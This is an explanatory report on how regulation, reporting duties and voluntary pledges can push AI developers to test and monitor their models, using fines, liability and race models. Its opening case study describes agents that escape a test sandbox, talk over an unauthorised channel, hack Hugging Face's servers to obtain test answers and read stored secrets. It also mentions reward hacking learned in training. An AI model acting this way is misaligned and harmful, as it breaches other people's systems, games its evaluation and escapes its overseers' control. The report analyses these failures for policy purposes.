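# How governments can get AI developers to build reliable systems: regulation, standards and reporting duties

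## Why developers may know how to build reliable AI and still not do it

Companies often know that more testing, closer monitoring and slower release would make their AI systems more reliable. They still do less of this than they could, because they pay for it themselves while much of the harm from failures falls on people who neither made nor bought the system. Aircraft, medicines and buildings can also hurt such people when they fail, so governments have long regulated them. Governments now use similar tools on AI by writing legal requirements, obliging companies to report failures and asking them for public promises. These tools are meant to make AI systems reliable, which means that the systems do what their developers and users intend, in unfamiliar conditions as well as tested ones, and that people notice and contain failures when they happen.

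A developer is a company that trains an AI model; the European Union's AI Act uses the word "provider". A deployer is a business or public body that uses a developer's model in its own product or work, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a rented model. General-purpose models can do many different tasks and go into many products, and frontier models are the most capable of these. Laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

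### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task on a computer over many steps. In July 2026, agents being tested in-house by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

OpenAI gives its fullest account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, and they went looking for the answers on other people's computers. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks. During the attack, the agents discussed tasks with one another over a channel they had no permission to use, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release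 did most of the damage. The agents gained nothing from the attack, as many of them already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR, a research institute that examined the agents' behaviour, counted roughly 700 of them attacking Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). California's lawyers say the attack lasted about two and a half days, which fits The Decoder's dates for the breach itself, 11 to 13 July. The six-day figure presumably includes the agents' earlier attempts.

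OpenAI admits it missed chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that the on-call staff traced it to the agents and decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders handling that response did not understand what the other team had seen in May. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI connected it to its agents, and it said so the next day. It now calls the incident a "warning shot" that "should never have occurred".

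California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says it resulted from a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims at the start of a case. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

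The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes e-mails, seen by its reporters, that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. OpenAI responded to the story by saying that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that somebody had warned OpenAI that its way of training models could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

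OpenAI's admissions are the strongest evidence here because they count against the company itself. They establish that people inside the company saw relevant signs about six weeks before the breach and that testing continued, but they don't establish California's claim about culture.

### What reliability asks of a developer

Most of the work is unglamorous. A developer has to test a model before release to learn what it can do and how it misbehaves. It has to contain the model during those tests, because a model that warrants testing for hacking may be able to hack real systems. Once the model is in use, inside or outside the company, someone has to monitor what it does and be able to respond. The developer has to record what the tests showed, which faults remain and who decided what, so that the person dealing with an outage in July can learn what was observed in May. It also has to be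 willing to delay when test results are bad.

ExploitGym was an example of the first item on that list. OpenAI was measuring a dangerous ability in order to decide what safeguards a released model would need, as a careful developer should. But its containment and monitoring fell short, and the monitoring failure is more telling because OpenAI already had the tool. It ran automated monitors, which read its models' written reasoning and flagged bad behaviour, on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in place by August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

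That estimate should be lowered slightly. The investigators had by then tuned their monitors on the same behaviour that occurred in the incident, so the version available in early July might have done worse. Even a weaker monitor, though, would have been more likely to catch the behaviour than one that was switched off.

In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left out its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a good reason to remove a safeguard that makes a model refuse to hack, but a weak reason to turn off monitoring, since a monitor can observe a model and raise an alarm without changing what the model can do.

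Other parts of the failure look more like ignorance than neglect. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the closed environment, and that the agents got past it using previously unknown flaws. Its investigators later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended means, which may have taught them to try. The incident therefore supports a narrower claim than California's. OpenAI may not have known how to build agents that would never try to get out of a closed environment, but it did know how to detect such attempts and had not applied that knowledge where the risk was high.

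### Why the knowledge does not become action

Carelessness is a possible but unsatisfying explanation, because Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during tests. Any developer faces four pressures, even one full of conscientious people.

Much of the harm from unreliable AI falls on people other than its developer. When OpenAI's staff got in touch, Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the intrusion and begun reconstructing it at the company's own expense. Hugging Face had also called in the FBI, The Decoder reports. The agents had got into a system belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and into several accounts on other services. None of those affected had any say in how OpenAI ran its test. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people other than the one who made the decision. The California Attorney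 General likewise objects that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments.

OpenAI bore some of the harm itself, though. The agents also broke into its own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets there. The company then paused training on its latest models, by its own account "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that suffers some of the damage has some reason to prevent it, but how much care it takes will depend on the sums involved.

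A developer may skip extra testing because its rivals could release first. Suppose it wants to hold a finished model back for two more months of tests. It loses little if its competitors also wait, but if they don't, it may lose customers and investors to companies that took less care, and the public gets a less carefully tested model anyway. Every developer could prefer that all of them wait and still be unwilling to wait alone. The executives' reported reply to the two worried employees was about a release date. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff who took concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Those staff were mainly worried about outsiders stealing the company's technology. That is a different danger from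 agents getting loose, but work on both depends on the same schedule and budget.

Developers can delay their work despite competition. After the incident, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and postponed its next major model, Astra, even though it still faced the same rivals. But it did so after a public attack on another company, and it had not paused in this way after the e-mails a few months earlier. The spokesperson's point that every major lab has this problem makes OpenAI look less unusual, but it also suggests that a remedy aimed at OpenAI alone would leave most of the danger in place.

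Customers cannot see how carefully a model was developed. A deployer can quickly compare two models' prices and answers, but it has no way to check whether the developer had its monitors running during tests. Careful developers therefore struggle to charge more, and careless ones lose few sales until something goes wrong in public. Even then, the facts come out slowly. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it could blame only an "autonomous AI agent system" and did not name a developer. How OpenAI found out is still in dispute. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity, whereas the California Attorney General says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI has answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. If that is true, a customer has no chance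 of getting the facts just by asking.

People who see a problem may lack the power to act on it. The two employees who wrote to executives could describe the risk but not stop the tests. One team saw the odd behaviour in May, and a different team dealt with the outage in July. The alert of 27 June was different because the on-call staff apparently could have stopped the test but judged that they did not need to. Authority would not have helped them unless they better understood what they were seeing.

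OpenAI's changes address both faults. The company has written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, somebody had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI's management wrote this rule, however, and can change it.

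### The instruments, before harm and after it

Governments have three main ways to push against these pressures. They differ in who decides what the developer must do.

Mandatory standards are requirements with legal force, set by a legislature or a body it appoints. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and keep them secure. A mandatory standard binds competitors at the same time, so a developer that takes two extra months is no longer the only one waiting. The drawback is that someone has to define good practice in advance, in a field where OpenAI's own validated test environment failed in a way its engineers had not foreseen.

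Reporting duties leave developers freer in how they work but require them to tell an authority when something goes wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to notify a state office of certain critical safety incidents. Such a duty mainly changes what outsiders can see, and it depends heavily on the developer noticing the incident. In July, OpenAI took at least a week to notice the Hugging Face attack, which may or may not count as a critical safety incident under the act.

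A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. OpenAI made one in August, when it announced that it now requires monitoring of its models' reasoning in all training and tests where models at or above a stated level of capability use software tools. The promise is specific, addresses the actual failure, and came within weeks, far faster than any legislature could have acted. Employees can also cite it when a deadline is near. But a company under enough competitive pressure can drop a promise unless a law requires it to keep its published commitments.

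Rules also differ in when they apply. Some apply before harm, such as a duty to test a model or keep it contained, and a developer can break them even if nobody is hurt. Others apply only after harm, such as liability, under which the injured party can claim compensation, or a suit like California's, which relies on the state's general law on public nuisance and unfair business practices. Rules that apply before harm cost every developer something, even those that would never have caused an accident. Rules that apply afterward spare careful developers and let companies find their own methods, but they deter only if somebody can trace the damage to its source and the company responsible can pay for it. Hugging Face had a capable security team, and the culprit came forward within days. A small firm without either advantage might never learn whose agents had been in its systems.

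## What a developer gains and loses by investing in reliability

A developer deciding whether to pay for more testing compares the price of the tests with the losses it expects them to prevent, but it mostly leaves out losses that fall on other people. How much this omission matters depends on the sums involved.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm after release, perhaps by disabling the computer systems of many businesses at once. A test programme costing $20 million would find enough faults to cut that chance to 2%. The expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) would then fall from $100 million to $40 million. Society would avoid $60 million of expected harm by spending $20 million, so the tests are well worth running.

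The developer, however, bears only a fifth of any harm, through repairs, lost customers and compensation. The tests would cut its own expected loss from $20 million to $8 million, saving it $12 million, but they cost $20 million. It is therefore $8 million better off skipping them, while society forgoes a net gain of $40 million. The developer would have to bear a third of the harm to break even on the tests.

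The real share is unknown and must vary widely between cases, but there are reasons to expect it to be low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that customers can make a company bear some of the cost of a dangerous product by paying less for it, but buyers of AI models can rarely tell which models are dangerous.

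### The penalty that would change the decision

Now suppose a law requires the tests, and an authority can fine a developer that skips them. Call the fine F, and call the probability that such a developer ends up paying it q. Skipping the tests now costs the developer an expected q × F, on top of the $12 million of extra harm it bears. It will run the tests if

q × F + $12 million > $20 million, which means q × F > $8 million.

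The same condition in general form is

q × F > C − s × (p₀ − p₁) × H

where C is the cost of the tests, s is the developer's share of the harm, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of harm without and with the tests, and H is the size of the harm. The right-hand side is the developer's shortfall, the amount by which the tests cost it more than they save it.

A single fine of $1 million cannot cover an $8 million shortfall, because a developer that skips testing is still $7 million better off even if the authority catches every offender. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover is $600 million, so the developer will test once q passes about 1.3% (8 divided by 600). The $1 million and 3% fines are close to the maximums in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, respectively. But for a smaller developer with a turnover of $200 million, 3% is only $6 million, which is too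 little even if detection is certain.

The timing of the authority's checks also matters. An authority that inspects developers before release can raise q by inspecting more of them. If it investigates only after something has gone wrong, q cannot exceed 5%, because nothing will go wrong for 95% of the developers that skip the tests. To get q above 1.3%, it would have to catch and fine more than a quarter of the remaining 5%.

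*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to India's data-protection law and adds the damage to a company's reputation. In its example, a company can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance or risk a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Complying is cheaper once the joint probability of a breach and a sanction passes about 2.9%. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. That is right for fines this large, but the $1 million fine would be too small to make compliance worthwhile even if the regulator detected every violation.

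An expected penalty just over $8 million is enough to make the developer fund this programme. It would not be enough for a $40 million programme with the same benefits, even though society would gain $20 million. To make the developer fund every programme worth its cost, the expected penalty would have to equal the $48 million of savings that go to other people. With a $600 million fine, that requires a q of 8%.

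### What each instrument changes

Fines are one way to close the gap. The other instruments act on different parts of the same calculation.

| Instrument | What it changes | Where the tests begin to pay in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | Raises q, the chance of a fine | With a $600 million fine, raising q from 1% to 2% lifts the expected fine from $6 million to $12 million |
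| Liability | Raises the developer's share of the harm | A share above one third |
| Public pledge to test | Adds a loss of reputation if the developer breaks it | For instance, a 10% chance of losing $100 million of business |
| Subsidy | Lowers the cost of the tests | A subsidy above $8 million |

Each of these measures has a weakness that the table doesn't show. A reporting duty requires a developer to supply evidence against itself, so a heavy fine may encourage it to hide that evidence. A developer loses nothing by breaking a pledge unless somebody notices and customers care. A subsidy doesn't depend on catching offenders, but some of the money will go to developers that would have run the tests anyway.

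Policies that are too weak on their own can be enough together to make the tests worthwhile for the developer. If liability raises the developer's share of the harm from a fifth to a quarter, the tests save it $15 million instead of $12 million. With a $2 million subsidy as well, the developer is still $3 million short of covering the cost of the tests. A $600 million fine more than makes up that difference if q is above 0.5%.

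### What the example leaves out

A developer that skips its tests may break several rules at once, for example by also publishing a false account of what it did. Nine separate fines of $1 million would exceed the shortfall if the developer were certain to pay them all. How a law counts violations can therefore matter as much as the maximum fine for each violation.

Nobody would know in advance that the tests cut the chance of harm from 5% to 2%. If the developer believes the cut is from 4% to 2%, it expects to save only $8 million. Its shortfall grows to $12 million, and the $600 million fine works only when q is above 2%. An optimistic developer is therefore harder to deter, and if it skips the tests, it also misses results that might correct its optimism.

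Authorities make mistakes too, and may fine a developer that did run the tests. If the chance of that is 1%, testing removes only part of the risk. With q at 2%, testing would save the developer $6 million in expected fines, not $12 million, and the developer would go back to skipping the tests. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) adds such errors to the basic theory of penalties, along with offenders who misjudge the chance or size of a sanction and cases where one person acts on behalf of another. The last of these is relevant to a large company, where the manager who cuts the tests to meet a deadline may have changed jobs before any fine arrives.

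The example also assumes that the developer cares only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption and call it a kind of worst case, since the people who run and staff AI companies also care whether their products hurt anyone. Such motives narrow the gap, but it would be unwise to count on them to cover $8 million every time.

### When the business using a model pays for its failures

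Many businesses compete with others that rent the same AI model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses such a market, in which one developer, the provider, sells access to several competing firms. These firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies lose reputation or pay fines for these accidents, and the provider does not.

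The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training that will benefit every firm. Each firm then negotiates its access fee, chooses how much to spend on further training for its own use, and decides how much to sell. Accidents become rarer as the training data grows, but each addition of data reduces them by less.

Competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer expensive mistakes has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Those captured sales raise the agency's profit but not the industry's total profit. With five firms whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm's own profit is about 2.3 times as sensitive to its costs as the industry's combined profit is.

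More competitors do not always make models safer, because competition also shrinks each firm's sales and profits, which leaves it with less reason to spend on preventing accidents. In Tsoy's model, when there are few firms, adding more can reduce total safety investment. Investment rises again when there are many firms, because the provider's work then benefits so many customers.

The provider may still spend too little on safety because it recovers through its fees only part of the value that its safety work creates for the firms. As a group, the firms would pay for more of this work, but each bargains separately and nobody collects contributions from all of them.

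In Tsoy's comparison of remedies, an audited minimum standard for the firms raises safety spending if it requires more than they would have spent anyway. A modest standard for the provider may only shift spending from the firms to the provider, because the firms cut their own spending as the provider's rises. Total spending increases only when the provider spends more than the firms would have spent by themselves. Fines for accidents also raise the total. But standards and fines both reduce profits, and a strict enough standard could make firms give up the model or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but the government has to pay for them. Tsoy suggests recovering part of a subsidy to the provider by taxing the companies that benefit.

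The comparison assumes perfect enforcement, in which audits work and fines are large enough that everyone complies. In the worked example, this requires q × F to always be big enough, which is usually the hardest thing for a government to achieve. The comparison therefore gives little guidance to an authority with few inspectors.

The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare does not count direct harm to consumers. It gives good reason to think that competition will reduce errors that drive away a business's own customers. It is much less relevant to cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which was not a customer in the test that went wrong.

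### The race between developers

The $20 million price of the tests does not include sales lost while they run. Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, each face the decision in the worked example. If only one runs the tests, it releases later and loses $30 million of business to the other. Suppose also that an accident at either company costs both of them a fifth of the $2 billion, because customers lose confidence in AI generally. The table shows what each gains or loses, in millions of dollars, compared with what would happen if both skipped the tests.

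| | Beta tests | Beta skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha tests** | Alpha +4, Beta +4 | Alpha −38, Beta +42 |
| **Alpha skips** | Alpha +42, Beta −38 | Alpha 0, Beta 0 |

If Alpha and Beta both test, each spends $20 million and saves $24 million, half from its own tests and half from its rival's. If only Alpha tests, it spends $20 million, saves $12 million and loses $30 million of business to Beta, which also saves $12 million from Alpha's tests without paying for any.

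If Beta tests, Alpha gains $42 million by skipping tests and only $4 million by testing. If Beta skips, Alpha breaks even by skipping too and loses $38 million by testing. Alpha is therefore better off skipping in either case. Beta faces the same choice, so both skip, although both would prefer that both test. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here only if each company suffers from the other's accidents. Otherwise, each company would be $8 million worse off if both tested than if both skipped, and neither would have reason to want a rule requiring tests, though the public still would.

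The formal study of this race in AI goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team that cuts safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Each team chooses the safety level at which these two effects balance.

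In a very simple model, skill can vary by as much as safety can, no team knows its own or its rivals' skill, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Under these assumptions, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, the risk disappears. These figures are not forecasts, but they show how the danger can depend on the number of rivals and how much they mind losing, even if the technology stays the same.

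A rule requiring both Alpha and Beta to test solves the problem if breaking the rule costs a company more than it saves. Skipping the tests is worth $38 million to each company whatever the other does, so the expected penalty has to exceed $38 million. With a $600 million fine, the probability of being fined, q, must be above 6.3%, nearly five times the 1.3% needed when there was no rival. But if both companies obey, neither loses business to the other, and each ends up $4 million better off than if both had skipped.

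Companies may therefore sincerely want a rule that they would not follow alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to support an international means of slowing AI development. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that when the market contains enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

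The rule has to cover every serious competitor. If it binds only Alpha, Alpha tests and loses $38 million while Beta collects $42 million. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised this objection in September 2026, arguing that American companies cannot pause because Chinese ones would not. The objection is strongest against a costly, general slowdown. A test programme that costs a company $20 million and takes a few weeks would give a foreign rival much less chance to get ahead.

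Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares how much the risk of catastrophe falls when one AI company slows down and when all of them do. The model has three companies racing through a period in which AI comes to surpass human scientists, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If one company slows to the pace that would suit all three best, its rivals slow only a little and the chance falls to 57%. If all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6%.

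The rule also has to cover whatever the companies are competing on. When every company in Gan's model has to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies respond by also putting more into speed, and the risk falls only to about 54%. Adding a common limit on speed lowers the risk to 4%. The exact figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible because a company forced to run better tests can try to recover the lost time elsewhere.

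Companies sometimes keep testing without a rule because they compete repeatedly. Suppose Alpha and Beta play the game in the table at every release, and each will test only as long as the other always has. Skipping the tests gains a company $38 million once and costs it $4 million at every later release. Testing is then the better choice only if the company values each release at more than about 90% of the one before. If the rival takes two releases to notice the skipped tests, that threshold rises to about 95%.

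Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which two firms can change speed at any moment and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, and when the risk is high enough, mutual racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that teams take more risks when they know one another's abilities. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and respond.

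There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. An unsafe move paid more and advanced the player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it raised that player's chance of a setback on winning. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not detectably change how often people played unsafe. Players made unsafe moves more often after their opponent had made one, and there was weaker evidence that they also did so when they fell behind. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the players were not running AI companies. Still, the results suggest that convincing a developer that its rivals are testing may do more than increasing an already large penalty.

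Being first is not always an advantage, either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release too early to beat their rivals, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants to a market often do better than the pioneers. Alpha would run the tests even without a rule if releasing second were worth more than $8 million to it.

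## Voluntary commitments and self-regulation

Alpha and Beta, the rival developers in the race example, would both gain if each could rely on the other to run its tests. A government that cannot or will not require the tests by law can still ask both companies to promise publicly to run them. No law obliges a company to keep such a voluntary commitment, so any pressure to keep it has to come from somewhere else.

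### How a promise can change conduct

A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers, staff or investors if it is found out. In the race between Alpha and Beta, skipping the tests saves $38 million. If the chance of being found out is 10%, keeping the promise makes financial sense only if exposure would cost the company more than $380 million.

Outsiders can expose a broken commitment only if they can recognise the breach. They can easily check whether a company kept a promise to publish the results of a named test before every release, but a promise to advance safety research, which companies made in a 2023 pledge, is so broad that almost any work could count as keeping it. American law adds some legal pressure to the risk to a company's reputation, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, and false claims about safety practices may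 qualify.

Companies may also keep a promise because their competitors are keeping it, as Alpha and Beta might over repeated releases. A shared pledge helps by defining in advance what counts as a breach, but it doesn't help Alpha find out whether Beta has committed one. Peer pressure therefore works only if signatories can see one another's conduct.

Companies sometimes make voluntary commitments to head off a harsher law, but they have this incentive only while such a law looks likely. A federal law in the United States doesn't look likely at present. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump continues to oppose AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. American developers have more reason to worry about state legislatures and the EU.

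Finally, a pledge can test a practice before it becomes law. Companies try the practice, and legislators put the parts that work into a statute. This only works if companies leave a record of what they did and what it achieved, and if legislators are willing to act on it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

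The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they committed to studying risks to society and applying AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

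These promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and they made no one responsible for checking compliance. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company could have avoided it indefinitely by staying slightly behind the leaders. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best.

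In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the pledge, and scored all 16 companies on every one. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on 76% of them; the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published itself by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

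The 16 companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The 17% average is based on a score of zero for Palantir on weights, but the detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%. The detailed scores also give an overall average of 53%. These differences don't change the overall pattern. The table shows the detailed scores by commitment, with separate averages for the seven companies that signed in July 2023 and the eight that signed in September.

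| Commitment | All 16 companies | July 2023 group | September 2023 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 38% | 13% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 71% | 41% |
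| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| **All 30 indicators** | **53%** | **69%** | **45%** |

The score for marking AI-generated content is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models received those points automatically. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%.

Wang and colleagues report average scores of 69% for the July signatories and 42.5% for the September signatories, a slightly wider gap than their detailed scores imply. They doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had at least 15 months to act, and suspect that the pledge suited the July group's business better. Inflection's result supports them. It signed in July but scored only 37%, below the September average. The other six July signatories averaged 74% and are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for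 safety work. Signing early therefore seems to have made little difference in itself. The high scorers were large developers that already did much of what the pledge described and had teams to write about it, whereas several September signatories hardly train models and had few model weights to protect.

### Disclosure and conduct

These scores measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. This is most likely for security, because developers have good reasons not to describe how they guard their weights. Some of the 11 developers that scored zero may have decent protection. Wang and colleagues accept this but reply that public documents showed at least one company meeting each security indicator, so the others could presumably disclose more.

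A company can also score well and behave badly. OpenAI earned every point for red-teaming, yet Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, its main model that year, into a single week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The scoring could not take this into account because it relied on what OpenAI chose to say about itself. It also could not have predicted the Hugging Face attack 19 months after the cut-off, when the company with the best score was running dangerous tests with its monitors off.

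Transformer also describes how little a company can do and still satisfy a vague promise. Google, Microsoft and Meta all offered rewards to people who reported flaws, but their programmes excluded "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, thought this arguably complied with the pledge. He also found clearer failures. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the pledge specifically mentioned such tests. Meta answered that it tested for the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

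The companies' own accounts of their compliance are no more reliable. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for this because the commitment was to share information beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its reward programme for reporting flaws without saying whether the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by keeping a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done to meet it, which at least helps critics check its claims.

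It is even harder to tell whether the pledge changed the companies' behavior. All 16 companies published their models' abilities, but a company trying to sell a model would do that anyway. None met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology, work that brings in no sales. This pattern would be expected if the companies mostly did what suited them, but it doesn't prove that they did. A proper test would require information on what the signatories were doing before July 2023, or a comparison with similar companies that never signed. The researchers suggest that future signatories publish a report six months after signing on what they changed as a result.

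### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. Each framework had to set thresholds, the levels of risk the company would consider intolerable, and explain what the company would do if a model approached one. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They were to publish their frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

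This design deals with several faults of the 2023 pledge. Anyone can check whether a company has published its framework by the due date, and can then compare the company's conduct with it. California has since turned the idea into law by requiring large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and follow them.

Each company writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds, so two companies can both comply while one accepts far more danger than the other. Some of the original sixteen companies also failed to publish a framework at all. The research institute METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, but only ten of them were among the sixteen. The other two were Magic and Nvidia.

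A company can also rewrite its framework when the commitments in it become inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026 and dropped an earlier promise to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up. It argued that one company's pause would achieve little if its competitors carried on.

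Both changes reflect the race between developers, in which an unconditional promise to hold back becomes a greater disadvantage as competition grows. OpenAI's clause has some merit in theory, because a company whose restraint depends on its rivals' restraint gives them a reason to hold back too. But this works only if each company can judge the others' safeguards accurately. Otherwise, a company can justify weakening its own safeguards merely because it suspects a rival has done so.

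### The June 2026 order on access before release

The second Trump administration came to office opposed to AI regulation, but in 2026 it began to seek voluntary commitments from developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, provides for developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release if they choose. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or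 pre-release approval.

A voluntary review can still be useful. The NSA may know of attack methods that a developer's own testers don't, and the order allows agencies to share their assessments with the developer. Early access also gives hospitals and banks time to repair their software before criminals can use the same model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers that the order builds substantial institutions even though it is voluntary, and calls it the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. If a later government wanted to make testing compulsory, it would already have the tests and the staff.

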